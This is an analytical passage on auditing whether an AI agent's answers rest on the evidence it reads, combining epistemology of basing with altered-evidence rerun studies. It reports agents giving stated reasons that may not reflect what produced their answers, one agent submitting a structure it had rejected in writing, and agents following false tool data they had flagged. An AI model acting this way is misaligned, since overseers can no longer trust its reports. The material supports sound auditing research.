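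Collecting more traces does not help if the evidence never varies in a relevant way. Suppose a company has a thousand traces, and in all of them the advisory listed the user's version as affected and the agent answered yes. An agent that always answers yes could have produced all of these traces. They cover only some of the agent's possible runs, and a hyperproperty can hold for a system but fail for a subset of its runs. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, without any rule for choosing between them. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, but if we keep only the runs in which it outputs the secret bit, the output reveals the secret.

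Clarkson and Schneider describe what an observer could learn about a hyperproperty by watching a system that the observer can restart at any time. An auditor with one finished trace can't restart the system.

### What one trace can still do

The proof rules out certainty, but a trace can still make dependence more or less probable. Suppose an auditor initially thinks that an agent is equally likely to be a reading agent or a predetermined one, but doesn't know which answer a predetermined agent would have settled on. The advisory lists 4.2 as affected, and the agent answers yes. A reading agent would do this with probability 0.95, because it occasionally makes a mistake. A predetermined agent would do it with probability 0.7, because a model that has to guess will often assume that an old version has a flaw. By Bayes' theorem,

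odds after the trace = odds before × (0.95 / 0.7) = 1 × 1.36

Odds of 1.36 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 0.58, so the trace has barely changed the auditor's opinion. If the auditor knew that any predetermined agent was certain to answer yes, the probability of dependence would fall slightly, to 0.49, because only an agent that reads the evidence could have made a mistake.

The next table compares this trace with three others. The figures are invented, and each row starts from even odds.

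| What the agent writes | Probability for a reading agent | Probability for a predetermined agent | Ratio | Probability of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes", when the advisory lists 4.2 as affected | 0.95 | 0.7 | 1.36 | 0.58 |
| "no", when the advisory lists 4.2 as safe | 0.95 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 0.76 |
| the version with the fix, when a guess would have to pick from 20 releases | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.95 |
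| a random six-digit number from the tool output | 0.95 | 0.000001 | 950,000 | 0.999999 |

A trace is informative to the extent that the answer would have been improbable without the evidence, so a trace is more informative when its answer contradicts what the model would have guessed. An auditor could estimate how likely an agent with a predetermined conclusion would be to give each answer by asking the same model the question many times without tools, but that would require more runs.

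Several weak traces can together provide strong evidence of dependence. If the agent correctly answers yes for ten different packages, and a predetermined agent's answers about them would be independent, the ratio is 1.36 to the tenth power, or about 21, and the probability of dependence rises to about 0.95. Ten runs on the same package would not have this effect, because a predetermined agent that answers yes once will answer yes every time. The ten packages would also be weaker evidence if the agent had a habit of answering yes.

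The random number gives by far the strongest evidence. An agent that did not use the tool output would have a one-in-a-million chance of writing the same six digits. Even an auditor who initially gave dependence a one-in-a-thousand chance would end up about 99.9 percent sure of it. This assumes the number is random and the agent could not have seen it elsewhere. ToolFailBench's planted values rely on the same effect.

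This is consistent with the proof, because an agent that would write 482913 no matter what it read could have left the same trace. But the auditor has no reason to expect such an agent.

However, the near-certainty applies only to where the number came from. Suppose 482913 is the advisory's reference number, and the agent answers "yes, fixed in 4.3 (reference 482913)". It almost certainly copied the number from the advisory. But the predetermined agent could have opened the advisory, copied the reference number and attached it to the answer it was going to give anyway. So the ratio of 950,000 to 1 adds almost no evidence about where the "yes" came from.

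Sometimes the number is the whole answer, for example when a user asks for the reading on an electricity meter. The answer then depends on the tool output, but the agent may have copied the number without considering whether it was the right reading. It might have copied the same number even if the output had carried the heading "test data from another meter". The trace is strong evidence that the agent used the number, but weaker evidence that the agent weighed it as evidence.

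### Two sources for one answer

The simple counterfactual definition has a problem when an agent has more than one good source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the centre. Either the corner legs or the centre leg alone would hold the table up. This is called overdetermination, which means that two or more causes are present and each is enough to produce the effect on its own. Similarly, a person may have two good reasons for a belief, either of which would have been enough. According to the Encyclopedia, the belief then rests on both, provided neither causes it in a deviant way. But on the simple definition it rests on neither, because the person would keep the belief after losing either one.

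We might try to repair the definition by imagining the reasons removed together. A belief would then rest on each reason in a group if the person would give up the belief after losing the whole group, but not after losing only part of it. This gives the right result for the person with two good reasons, but it wrongly implies that an agent's belief can rest on a source the agent has but doesn't use.

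Suppose the model learned in training that 4.3 fixed the flaw, and the agent also reads an advisory that names 4.3. The table shows what three possible agents would answer if their sources were different.

| Agent | Without the advisory | Without the memory | Without either | With an advisory that names 4.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the advisory, with memory in reserve | 4.3 | 4.3 | no answer | 4.4 |
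| Follows memory, with the advisory in reserve | 4.3 | 4.3 | no answer | 4.3 |
| Follows memory and can't use the advisory | 4.3 | no answer | no answer | 4.3 |

The first two agents respond in the same way whenever a source is missing, so any definition that considers only the loss of evidence must treat them alike. They differ when the advisory contradicts the memory, because only the first bases its answer on the advisory. In the actual run, all three agents answer "yes, fixed in 4.3" and can leave the same trace.

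McCain's conditions misclassify the agent that keeps the advisory in reserve. But some philosophers would accept that its answer rests on the advisory. Their view goes back to a thought experiment from 1971.

### The superstitious lawyer

Keith Lehrer imagined a lawyer whose client is on trial for eight murders. The evidence indicates that the client committed the first seven, and everyone believes that he committed the eighth as well. But the lawyer has absolute faith in tarot cards, and he believes that the client is innocent of the eighth murder because the cards indicate it. He then goes back over the evidence, finds a complicated line of reasoning that shows the client's innocence of that murder, and recognises that it is correct. The reasoning alone, however, could not overcome his strong desire to believe that the murderer of all eight victims has been found, and only his faith in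 the cards can.

Lehrer thought that the reasoning could still give the lawyer knowledge. If so, a belief can rest on a reason that neither causes nor sustains it. The case is just as much a problem for the simple counterfactual definition. The lawyer would believe in his client's innocence because of the cards even if he had never found the reasoning, and he would not believe it if the cards had shown nothing, even if he knew the reasoning.

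Alvin Goldman disagreed, and the Encyclopedia quotes him as saying that if the lawyer forms his belief solely because of the cards, "it seems intuitively wrong to say that he knows". Robert Audi supported the same verdict with counterfactuals, which Korcz sets out. The lawyer would have believed that the client, or the client's spouse, was guilty if the cards had indicated it. He would also have believed that the client was innocent even if the client had been guilty.

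Korcz replies that these objections depend on the cards being unreliable. If the cards were always right and the lawyer knew this, his faith in them would be rational, and the reasoning he found could make his belief even better justified.

An agent that already knows the answer and then finds good evidence for it is in a similar position. Its memory corresponds to the cards, and the advisory to the reasoning. It might even write, correctly, that the advisory establishes that 4.3 fixed the flaw. Some may doubt that a person could recognise a proof and not be moved by it, but this is easier to imagine in an agent. In the chemistry run described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected a structure in writing and then submitted it.

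Korcz's reply is less reassuring for agents than for the lawyer, because a model's memory goes out of date when the maintainers amend an advisory. Audi's objections then apply to that memory even if it was reliable at first.

### Reasons that would have caused the belief

Marshall Swain tried to preserve Lehrer's verdict without giving up the link between reasons and causes. He calls a reason that did not cause a belief but *would have* caused it a pseudo-overdeterminant, and counts it as a basis. In the Encyclopedia's version of his definition, an event c is a pseudo-overdeterminant of an event e if:

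1. c did not cause e.
2. Some other events did cause e.
3. If none of those other events had occurred, but c and e had occurred anyway, c would have caused e.

The words "and e" in the third condition distinguish Swain's account from the simple counterfactual. We suppose that the lawyer still believes in his client's innocence without the cards, rather than asking whether he would, and then ask what would have caused the belief. His desire to see the client as guilty would have prevented the belief, so it can't be present in the situation we are imagining. Nothing then stops the reasoning from convincing him, so the reasoning would have caused his belief. On Swain's account, his actual belief therefore rests on that reasoning.

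Swain adds that we should change the person's other beliefs and reasons as little as possible. Korcz also warns against treating the third condition as a prediction of what would actually have happened. If the lawyer hadn't read the cards, he might have been run over by a bus and never formed the belief, but that possibility is irrelevant to Swain's definition.

In the running example, the definition counts the advisory as a basis for the answer of the agent that keeps it in reserve. If that agent had no memory of the fix but still answered "4.3", the advisory would have produced the answer. Similarly, if Miss Not would have turned to the evidence had Mansour looked harmless, Swain's account implies that her actual verdict rests on the evidence, although she ignored it. This makes the account a poor guide for an auditor, because it counts good reasons that were available as substitutes but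 did not decide the case.

An agent may also have several sources in reserve. Jonathan Kvanvig explained the problem with the example of a lamp that a timer turns on at seven o'clock. Someone would have used the switch if the timer had failed, so the working timer "buried" this other possible cause. One possible cause can also bury another. Suppose an agent without any memory of the fix would have relied on the title in the search results, "Flaw in 4.2, fixed in 4.3", and would have turned to the advisory only if the title had been missing too. Both the memory and the title then bury the advisory. Korcz thinks Swain must remove everything actually present that buries another source in this way.

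Kvanvig also considered layers that are not present. Without the cards, for example, the lawyer might have read and believed a tabloid story about his client's innocence. Korcz replies that this doesn't count, because the story is not part of the lawyer's current situation. Likewise, a blog post that the agent might have found in a different search would not matter.

### Where Swain's account goes wrong

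Korcz's own objection is more serious. He imagines a doubtful lawyer whose cards lead her to believe that her client is innocent purely because of his character. The evidence shows that he could not have obtained the murder weapon, but she dismisses it because it has nothing to do with his character, and assumes that he got hold of the weapon somehow. Her belief in his innocence doesn't rest on evidence that she rejects. But without the cards, she would have had no reason to doubt the evidence, and it would have convinced her. Swain's account therefore implies that her belief does rest on it. Swain could reply that she might have doubted the evidence even without the cards, but her doubts would then have had a new cause or no cause, and Korcz argues that this would depart further from the actual situation.

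An agent could make the same mistake as the doubtful lawyer. Suppose it wrongly remembers that the flaw was in the package's network code. According to the advisory, the flaw is in the file-handling code, so the agent decides that the advisory is wrong and answers "yes, fixed in 4.3" from memory. Without the memory, it would have trusted the advisory and given the same answer. On Swain's account, its answer rests on a document that it has explicitly rejected.

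In *Basing Beliefs on Reasons*, Tolliver (1982) attacked Swain's account with a case about a pendulum. A physics student knows how to calculate a pendulum's period, the time of one complete swing, from its length, and its length from its period. She measures the length of a pendulum and calculates the period. Her belief about the period rests on her belief about the length, not the other way round. Tolliver argues that if she had not measured the length but had somehow still held both beliefs, her belief about the period would have caused her belief about the length. Swain's account therefore implies that her belief about the length rests on the period she calculated from that length.

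The Encyclopedia suggests a possible reply. To get from the period to the length, the student would have to make an inference that she didn't actually make. If Swain excluded such inferences, the period would no longer count as a basis. Tolliver gave up on causal accounts and developed a doxastic one.

The problem in the pendulum case can also arise with agents that write notes. Suppose an agent remembers that 4.3 fixed the flaw, works out that 4.2 must be the last affected version, and writes that conclusion in its notes. Anyone who read the notes and knew that 4.3 came after 4.2 could work out that 4.3 contains the fix. Without the restriction on extra inferences, Swain's account would imply that the agent's belief about 4.3 rests on the note, even though the agent derived the note from that belief. An auditor reading the trace could make the same mistake, because the note comes before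 the final answer and looks like a step towards it.

Korcz agrees with Swain that any reason for a belief would have caused that belief in at least some circumstances. But he doesn't see how to specify those circumstances in a way that yields a satisfactory definition.

### Evidence that arrives after the answer

Patrick Bondy argued in 2016 that a plausible account of basing must use counterfactual concepts. Bondy and Carter give a simpler version of Swain's condition, which they attribute to both Swain and Bondy. In this version, a reason that isn't an actual cause of a belief can still be a basis for it if the reason causes the belief in close possible situations where the actual cause is absent and the person still has both the belief and the reason. They acknowledge that most philosophers reject this condition.

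Bondy and Carter consider a "debasing demon" invented by Jonathan Schaffer. The demon makes a person form a belief by a blind guess, and later makes it seem to her that she formed it on good evidence. Schaffer worries that any of our beliefs could be like this without our noticing. Bondy and Carter argue that the demon is impossible on every leading account of basing. On Swain's condition, for example, the belief is based on the good evidence as soon as the person has that evidence, because the evidence would have caused the belief if she had held both without having guessed.

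This result addresses the worry about demons, but it shouldn't reassure auditors, because an agent that only looks for confirmation can meet Swain's condition. Suppose an agent guesses "fixed in 4.3" and then searches until it finds an advisory that agrees. If the advisory would have produced the answer without the guess, Swain's condition implies that the answer now rests on the advisory, even though the agent might have ignored any advisory that disagreed.

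In a later chapter, *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*, Bondy and Carter defend Lehrer's verdict without relying on what the evidence would have caused. They replace his story with a simpler one, in which a lawyer works for a group of brain scientists who have made sure that no evidence about her client's guilt or innocence has any causal effect on her. She reasons carefully, recognises that the evidence shows her client to be innocent, and would let it affect her belief if she could. Bondy and Carter think that she infers his innocence from the evidence, and that her belief therefore rests on it even though it has no effect on her. They contrast her with Sam, who sees a reliable forecast of rain but doesn't trust forecasts, and believes it will rain only because she woke up feeling sure of it. Sam's belief does not rest on the forecast. On their view, the difference is that the lawyer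 takes the evidence to support her belief, while Sam doesn't take the forecast to support hers.

If they are right, an answer could be based on an advisory but lack evidential dependence, because no change to the advisory would have altered the answer. Bondy and Carter accept a similar point about Lehrer's lawyer. They argue that his belief is justified, but they don't claim that it is knowledge, because he could easily have drawn a different card and believed something false.

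## What does rerunning the agent with altered evidence establish?

A single trace doesn't show how the agent would have answered with a different advisory, but an auditor who can run the agent again can test this with an altered-evidence rerun. The auditor returns the run to the point where the agent opened the advisory, substitutes an advisory that names 4.4 as the first safe version, and lets the agent continue. The reading agent should now answer "yes, fixed in 4.4", while the predetermined agent should still answer "yes, fixed in 4.3".

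### How to run the experiment

1. Choose a tool output that might matter to the answer. Restore the agent's context, files and settings to their state just before that output arrived.
2. Replace the output with an altered one, and discard everything the agent wrote or did afterwards.
3. Let the agent continue until it answers.
4. Repeat this many times, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently.
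5. Do the same number of reruns with the original output, and compare how often the answer changes in each set.

The auditor has to discard the later text because a sentence such as "so the fix is in 4.3" would reveal what the original advisory contained.

*ReplayRCA* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed runs, checks the restoration before it changes anything. It re-executes every recorded action and confirms that each tool output is identical, byte for byte, to the recorded one. It also runs a comparison, called a paired placebo in the paper, that replays the agent's original action through the same machinery.

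An auditor can change what the agent sees without changing its environment. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026), the harness leaves the environment alone and shows the agent current information, information from an earlier state, or nothing. In the running example, the harness would edit the advisory before the model receives it, and the database would keep the original. If the agent then searched again, it might find the original text and return to 4.3. To prevent this, the auditor must make the same change in later tool outputs.

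Letting the agent continue to the end can reveal effects that a test of the last step would miss. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) studied a search agent built on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One task was to find the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii. The first passage the agent found gave the governor's name, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The agent needed that name to look up the party.

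Mukhopadhyay and colleagues deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, and replayed the rest of the run. This gave 23,322 observations from 1,000 questions. In 35.7 percent of them, the document did not help a model that saw only that document and the question, but deleting it made the agent's run worse on a combined measure of its answer, its next search and the number of turns it needed. Some of these differences may be random, because the researchers compared each altered run with the original run and not with fresh unaltered reruns. The setting they used reduced but did not eliminate randomness in the model's output.

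Runs also diverge quickly after a change. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes an agent that navigates websites. When the researchers removed the agent's original choice from its list of options, the altered and original runs chose the same next action in only 28.1 percent of pairs. Comparing final answers is therefore more useful than matching the runs step by step.

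### Measuring the effect

AlHamidi, Khanbayov and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity Is Not Repairability*, write the effect of altered evidence as a difference between two rates:

Δ = δ_altered − δ_unaltered

Here δ_altered is the probability that a rerun with altered evidence gives a different answer from the original run, and δ_unaltered is the same probability for a rerun with the original evidence. Suppose an auditor does 20 reruns of each kind for both agents in the running example, with these invented results:

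| Agent | Changed answers, original advisory | Changed answers, altered advisory | Estimated Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading agent | 2 of 20 (0.10) | 17 of 20 (0.85) | 0.75 |
| Predetermined agent | 2 of 20 (0.10) | 3 of 20 (0.15) | 0.05 |

If the reruns are independent and there are k of each kind, the variance of the estimate is

[δ_altered(1 − δ_altered) + δ_unaltered(1 − δ_unaltered)] / k

For both agents this comes to about 0.011, so the standard error, its square root, is about 0.10. Random variation could easily produce the predetermined agent's 0.05 but not the reading agent's 0.75.

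AlHamidi and colleagues applied the measure to an agent that answers questions about long videos. The agent retrieves frames, a model describes them in words, and the agent answers from the descriptions. The researchers kept the choice of frames fixed and reran only the description and the answer, with either the original frames or frames scrambled beyond recognition. Over 1,258 questions, the answer changed in 63.9 percent of reruns with scrambled frames and 34.6 percent of reruns with intact ones, so Δ was 29.3 percentage points. Without the intact reruns, an auditor would have attributed the full 63.9 points to the evidence, more than twice Δ.

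The average effect was nearly the same when the researchers repeated the experiment, but the results for individual questions were much less stable. With three reruns of each kind, the estimate for a question can take only seven values, and it was exactly zero for about 31 percent of questions. In one run of the experiment, 372 questions had an estimate of zero. With ten reruns of each kind, 180 of these estimates became positive, 70 became negative and 122 stayed at zero. A few reruns per question are enough to estimate an agent's average effect, but an auditor checking a particular answer needs more.

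### When the answer stays the same

An agent's answer can survive altered evidence because the agent ignored that evidence, but there are other explanations. In an experiment reported in *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, most answers survived. The researchers started from runs in which agents had correctly answered questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They replaced one tool output that was important to the run and left later outputs unaltered. They did this 3,175 times, with three models and six kinds of alteration.

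In 87.5 percent of the judged runs, the agent still reached the right answer. In 54.8 percent, it did so without saying that the earlier evidence was wrong. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94 to 98 percent of cases and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in 71 to 78 percent.

These recoveries don't show that the agents ignored the altered output. Later tool calls returned unaltered results, so an agent could find the correct fact by searching again, remember it, or recognise the altered output as false. The agents often noticed when evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant but usually missed errors in fluent text, so in many of the silent recoveries they probably relied on another source of the fact rather than recognising the altered one as wrong. The 12.5 percent of wrong answers may not all be due to the alteration, because some reruns of a successful run would fail even without it.

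Other sources are a particular problem for experiments that only delete evidence. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tests whether such experiments can tell if a claim came from a cited passage or from the model's memory. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, deleting one passage scored 0.541 to 0.667 across six models, and deleting the whole context scored 0.619 to 0.751. An advisory that names 4.4 is a better test, because the model's answer then can't match both the advisory and its memory.

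The same fact may also appear in several places. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) hid parts of long visual documents and checked whether models still answered correctly. For 41 to 56 percent of items, hiding one statement of the fact left the answer correct, but hiding every statement of it made the answer wrong. Hiding random areas of the same size changed only 3.7 to 10.1 percent of answers, so most of the effect came from losing the fact.

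An auditor who suspects such overdetermination should therefore remove or alter several sources together. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) divides credit between interacting steps using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. Suppose an advisory and a blog post both name 4.3, and the agent gives that answer unless both are missing. Removing the advisory first changes nothing, but removing it after the blog post changes the answer. The Shapley value averages the advisory's effect over the two orders, which gives (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, and the blog post also gets 0.5. Removing each source only on its own would give neither any credit. But the Shapley value still can't show which source the agent followed and which it would have used only if the other were missing.

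### Seeing a value and answering with it

An agent can also create a second source itself. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) gave agents 158 multiple-choice questions to answer with PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water. The harness either pasted PHREEQC's long report into the model's context or saved it as a file and gave the agent a table of contents. The agent could also have PHREEQC write chosen quantities to a second file, which contained the same values with more digits.

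PHREEQC always returns the same results for the same input, so Zhang and colleagues could re-execute all 11,007 of the agents' simulator calls. For each run with a numerical answer, they checked whether the agent had computed the correct value, whether that value had appeared in a tool output the agent received, and whether the agent had chosen the matching option. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2 in percent.

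| How the agent received the report | Computed the value | Saw it, if computed | Answered correctly, if seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| In its context | 65.0 | 96.6 | 95.3 |
| As a file | 67.2 | 92.4 | 83.5 |
| As a file, with an instruction to round correctly | 66.4 | 89.0 | 81.5 |
| As a file, with an instruction to answer from the report | 63.1 | 95.4 | 98.8 |

When the report was a file, GPT-5.2 often didn't open it and read the second file instead. In one question, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the second file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.2 cut off the last digits and chose 2.750, as did GPT-5.1. An instruction to round correctly did not solve the problem, but an instruction to use the report did.

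These runs differed both in their simulations and in how the agent received the report. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues stopped GPT-5.2's runs on 131 questions at the first successful simulation, then continued each run three times with the report in the agent's context and three times with the report as a file. The agent answered correctly in 280 of 393 continuations with the report in its context and 243 of 393 with the file, a difference of 9.4 percentage points. The simulation was the same in both conditions, so the difference came from how the agent received the report.

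This experiment changed the form of the evidence but not its content, so it can't show directly that an answer depended on the result. An agent that saw the right value and then guessed the right option would count as correct. But guessing can't explain most of the correct answers, since no model scored above 46.2 percent without the simulator.

An auditor who altered the value only in the report might wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored the simulation. If the agent had read the value in the second file, it would give the same answer, and that answer would still rest on the simulation. The auditor would therefore have to change the value in both files.

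### Predicting how the answer should change

A rerun is more informative if the auditor specifies in advance how the answer should change. *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (Turk, 2026) does this for cancer treatment. One of the 12 alterations changes a patient's tumour from positive to negative for HER2, a protein that certain drugs target. The model being tested should then stop recommending those drugs. A second language model compares the recommendations before and after the change, and gives 1 for the expected change, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for none. The average is the tested model's causal sensitivity score.

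Turk tested six models on 224 cases. GPT-5.4 had the lowest sensitivity, 0.309, but ranked fourth in agreement with expert recommendations. Grok 4.20 had the highest sensitivity, 0.473, but ranked last in agreement. Turk acknowledges that with only six models, the two rankings could easily differ by chance. Turk also ran each original and altered case only once per model, so the study could not estimate random variation. Specifying the expected direction of the change reduces this problem, because a random change is less likely to match the prediction.

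In another test, models had to use a tool to open sections of the patient's chart, and Turk altered the record of past surgery in 100 cases. All six models averaged seven or eight calls per case and opened the section on procedures at similar rates, so a structural check would have found little difference between them. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.273, compared with 0.070 when it received the chart directly, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.050 both times. Turk suggests that GPT-5.4 has access to the information but responds less to it.

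Turk's grading method may exaggerate this contrast. Claude Opus 4.7 judged GPT-5.4's recommendations, while GPT-5.4, the more lenient judge, graded those of the other five models. When Opus judged all six in the test without tools, GPT-5.4 still came last, but the gap between it and the next model shrank from 8.5 to 2.7 percentage points.

Some models may also have been right not to change their recommendations. Three medical professionals reviewed 49 of the surgery alterations, and 29 seemed incoherent to at least one reviewer. For example, some alterations added a curative operation to the chart of a patient whose cancer had already spread. Others could delete the record of an operation but leave notes that described the patient as "post-op". A careful doctor might suspect an error in the chart and keep the original recommendation, but a model that does so scores 0 under Turk's rule. Scores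 remained low on the 20 coherent alterations, but 20 is a small number to divide between six models.

The running example has the same difficulty. If the auditor changes 4.3 to 4.4 in the advisory but not in the title of the search result, an agent that keeps its answer may have noticed the inconsistency and trusted the title.

### When the answer changes

If an agent's answer changes much more often when its evidence is altered than when it isn't, the evidence made a difference. But the agent may just have deferred to its tools. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this deference by putting false information into the outputs of three tools and measuring how often 14 models included it in their answers. They also measured this "adoption rate" on questions that a model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

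| Tool | Example of the false information | Adopted, all questions | Adopted, questions the model could answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | a former chancellor of Germany in place of the current one | 68.0 percent | 56.4 percent |
| A second agent that summarises documents | one main claim replaced by a false one | 40.1 percent | 26.8 percent |
| Program that runs code | a number off by 1 to 100 percent, sometimes with the wrong sign | 35.5 percent | 33.5 percent |

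The last column is good evidence against the predetermined agent in these cases. The models could produce the right answer from memory or by their own calculation, but the tool's output often determined what they wrote. For example, all 14 models knew without searching that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered "Albert II" after reading altered search results.

Trusting a tool over memory is often reasonable. An agent that remembers a former chancellor should believe a current search result that names the new one, and the models adopted false search results more often for facts that change quickly. They were also somewhat selective about which false values they adopted. The adoption rate for web search was 12.6 percent when the false value had nothing to do with the question, such as "11" as the name of the chancellor, compared with 36.9 percent for invented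 names and implausible numbers.

Even so, the models often showed poor judgement. In the code-tool runs where two Qwen models gave the false number, their reasoning had first mentioned a conflict 87.9 and 96.0 percent of the time. In one experiment, six models adopted false outputs from the code tool 40.2 percent of the time, but only 1.8 percent of the time when the user supplied the same outputs in the prompt. The models also had different tools available in the two conditions, so the source of the information may not explain the whole gap.

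Sensitivity to evidence and sound evaluation of it are therefore different abilities. A sensitive agent changes its answer when the evidence changes, while an agent that evaluates evidence soundly does so when, and only when, the new evidence justifies it. Yang and colleagues found that instructing six models to compare search results with prior knowledge reduced their adoption of false results from 75.4 to 67.6 percent. But it also reduced their accuracy with correct results from 94.2 to 90.9 percent, so part of the effect was that the models relied less on search results in general. An instruction to verify conflicting results with more tool calls reduced adoption of false results less, to 70.0 percent, but left accuracy with correct results at 94.2 percent. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar trade-off, in which a model's readiness to revise its beliefs can correct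 weak ones but also overwrite strong ones that are correct.

Sensitivity to evidence can do harm over a whole conversation. In *AgentDrift*, Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) tested seven models as financial advisers in 23-turn conversations with 10 users. They ran each conversation once with true market data and once with false data. To make the false data, they inverted a 1-to-5 risk scale, so that Tesla's 5 became a 1, and changed the other figures and the news headlines to match.

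Wu and colleagues measured how far the recommended stocks differed between the two conversations, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The average was 0.27 to 0.67, depending on the model. They also repeated conversations with true data to measure random variation. The models they ran on their own computers gave identical recommendations each time, but the recommendations of models they used over the internet differed by 0.174 to 0.230. For the internet models, the difference with false data was only 1.75 to 2.21 times the difference between repeats with true data, so around half of it would probably have arisen anyway.

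The agents recommended at least one stock that was too risky for the user in 65 to 93 percent of turns with false data, compared with 46 to 78 percent with true data. In 1,563 turns with false data, no agent explicitly questioned whether the data were reliable. *Sell Me This Stock*, a later version of the study with eight models, reports that Claude Sonnet detected the manipulation in about 2 percent of turns but didn't change its recommendations.

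These agents behaved like the reading agent. Tesla would be a sensible recommendation for a cautious investor if it really had the lowest risk score. Wu and colleagues expected this lack of scepticism because developers design agents to rely on tool data. But the models had probably also learned in training that Tesla is a volatile stock, and a good adviser would have weighed that against the risk score.

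### Choosing controls

A single alteration can't distinguish neglect from careful judgement, or careful judgement from deference, but an auditor can separate them by combining several alterations. The table shows what we would expect from a careful agent, an agent that defers to whatever it read last, and the predetermined agent. The careful and deferential agents use only what they find during the run.

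| Change to the evidence | Careful agent | Deferential agent | Predetermined agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the advisory but keep its facts | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Name 4.4 throughout the advisory and the search results | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| List 4.2 as safe throughout | "no" | "no" | 4.3 |
| Add a line, clearly about another package, that names 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Remove the advisory and every other mention of the fix | "I can't tell" | "I can't tell" | 4.3 |

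Rewording the advisory does not change its meaning. If rewording alters the answer as often as naming 4.4 does, the agent is probably reacting to the wording or to any change at all. The changes to 4.4 and to "safe" reverse the meaning of the evidence but keep its topic and style, so they test whether the agent uses the advisory's content. The sensitivity reward in Proof-of-Use, by contrast, tests only whether the agent can recognise relevance.

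A careful agent should reject the line about another package, so including it lets the auditor distinguish the careful agent from the deferential one. The predetermined agent also rejects that line, so the auditor needs the reversals to tell it from the careful agent. Removing every mention of the fix tests whether the agent has another source, such as its memory, but not whether it normally relies on that source, so the auditor should give more weight to the reversals.

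### From the reruns back to the original run

A rerun tests how the agent tends to behave when given certain evidence, not what it did in the original run. An agent might read the advisory carefully in half of its runs and answer from memory in the other half. Reruns would reveal this mixture, but not which of the two the agent did in the original run.

How much they reveal about the original run depends on the two rates of changed answers. Take the reading agent's invented results and imagine 100 ways the random choices in a run could turn out. With the original advisory, the agent gives its original answer in 90 of them. With the altered advisory, it gives that answer in only 15. Even if all 15 are among the 90, the answer must change in the other 75. So if the original run was a typical one, the probability that the altered advisory would have changed its answer is at least

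Δ / (1 − δ_unaltered) = 0.75 / 0.90 ≈ 0.83

Suppose the agent that reads carefully only half the time gives the original answer in 90 of 100 cases with the original advisory and in 50 of 100 with the altered one. The probability that the answer in the original run depended on the advisory is then at least 40/90, or 0.44. It is at most 50/90, or 0.56, because the original answer is absent in only 50 of the cases with the altered advisory. The auditor would know a lot about the agent's tendencies but would still be close to guessing whether the advisory made the difference in the original run. With 20 reruns of each kind, these limits would also be uncertain.

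The inference is therefore strongest when unaltered reruns almost always reproduce the original answer and altered ones almost always change it. The reruns must also use the same model version, instructions and settings, and faithfully restore the state the agent was in. A restoration can look faithful when it isn't. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each state five times. The five copies of each state always behaved the same as one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time.

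The saved states did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which calls failed. All five copies started from the same wrong position, so they matched each other but not the original run. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position too, every copy matched the original. The experiment shows that an auditor should compare unaltered reruns with the original run and not only with each other. It doesn't show how often such errors would change an agent's answer, because Pakhomov and Nijkamp used a fixed program in place of a language model and the differences never affected the final result.

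If an auditor can replay a run with the same random choices and change only the evidence, the result can support a conclusion about that run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that such a replay may be impossible for models that companies run on their own servers. When it is, the auditor has to compare how often different answers occur over many reruns.

Even an exact replay may not show how the agent reached its original answer. Suppose an agent recalls 4.3, skims the advisory, finds the same number, and answers 4.3. If the advisory named 4.4, the mismatch would make the agent read it closely and change its answer. The original answer therefore has evidential dependence. But the closer reading happens only in the rerun, so the rerun doesn't settle whether the agent based its original answer on the advisory or on its memory.

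## Do the agent's stated reasons show what its conclusion rests on?

Agents often state reasons for their conclusions. The agent in the running example might write "The advisory lists 4.2 as affected, so the answer is yes", or attach a citation to its answer. On the causal and counterfactual accounts, a stated reason is only a clue, because what an answer rests on depends on what produced it or would have produced it. On the doxastic account, a stated reason can be more than a clue, because a belief rests on a reason if the believer takes the reason to support it.

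### Taking a reason to support a belief

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Tolliver's doxastic account, a person bases a belief b on a reason r at a given time if and only if:

1. She believes both b and r.
2. She believes that the truth of r is evidence for the truth of b.
3. If she had come to believe r for the first time at that moment, she would have become more confident that b is at least as likely as she now thinks.

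The third condition gives the relation a direction, which Tolliver needed for the pendulum case. Learning the pendulum's length makes the student more confident about the period she calculates from it. According to Tolliver, her belief about the period would not make her more confident about the length, because she needed the length to calculate the period.

None of these conditions requires r to cause b. The predetermined agent can meet all three, if it has beliefs at all, by reading the advisory, recognising that it supports "fixed in 4.3", and becoming more confident. Tolliver similarly wanted to say that the belief of Lehrer's superstitious lawyer rests on reasoning that did not cause it.

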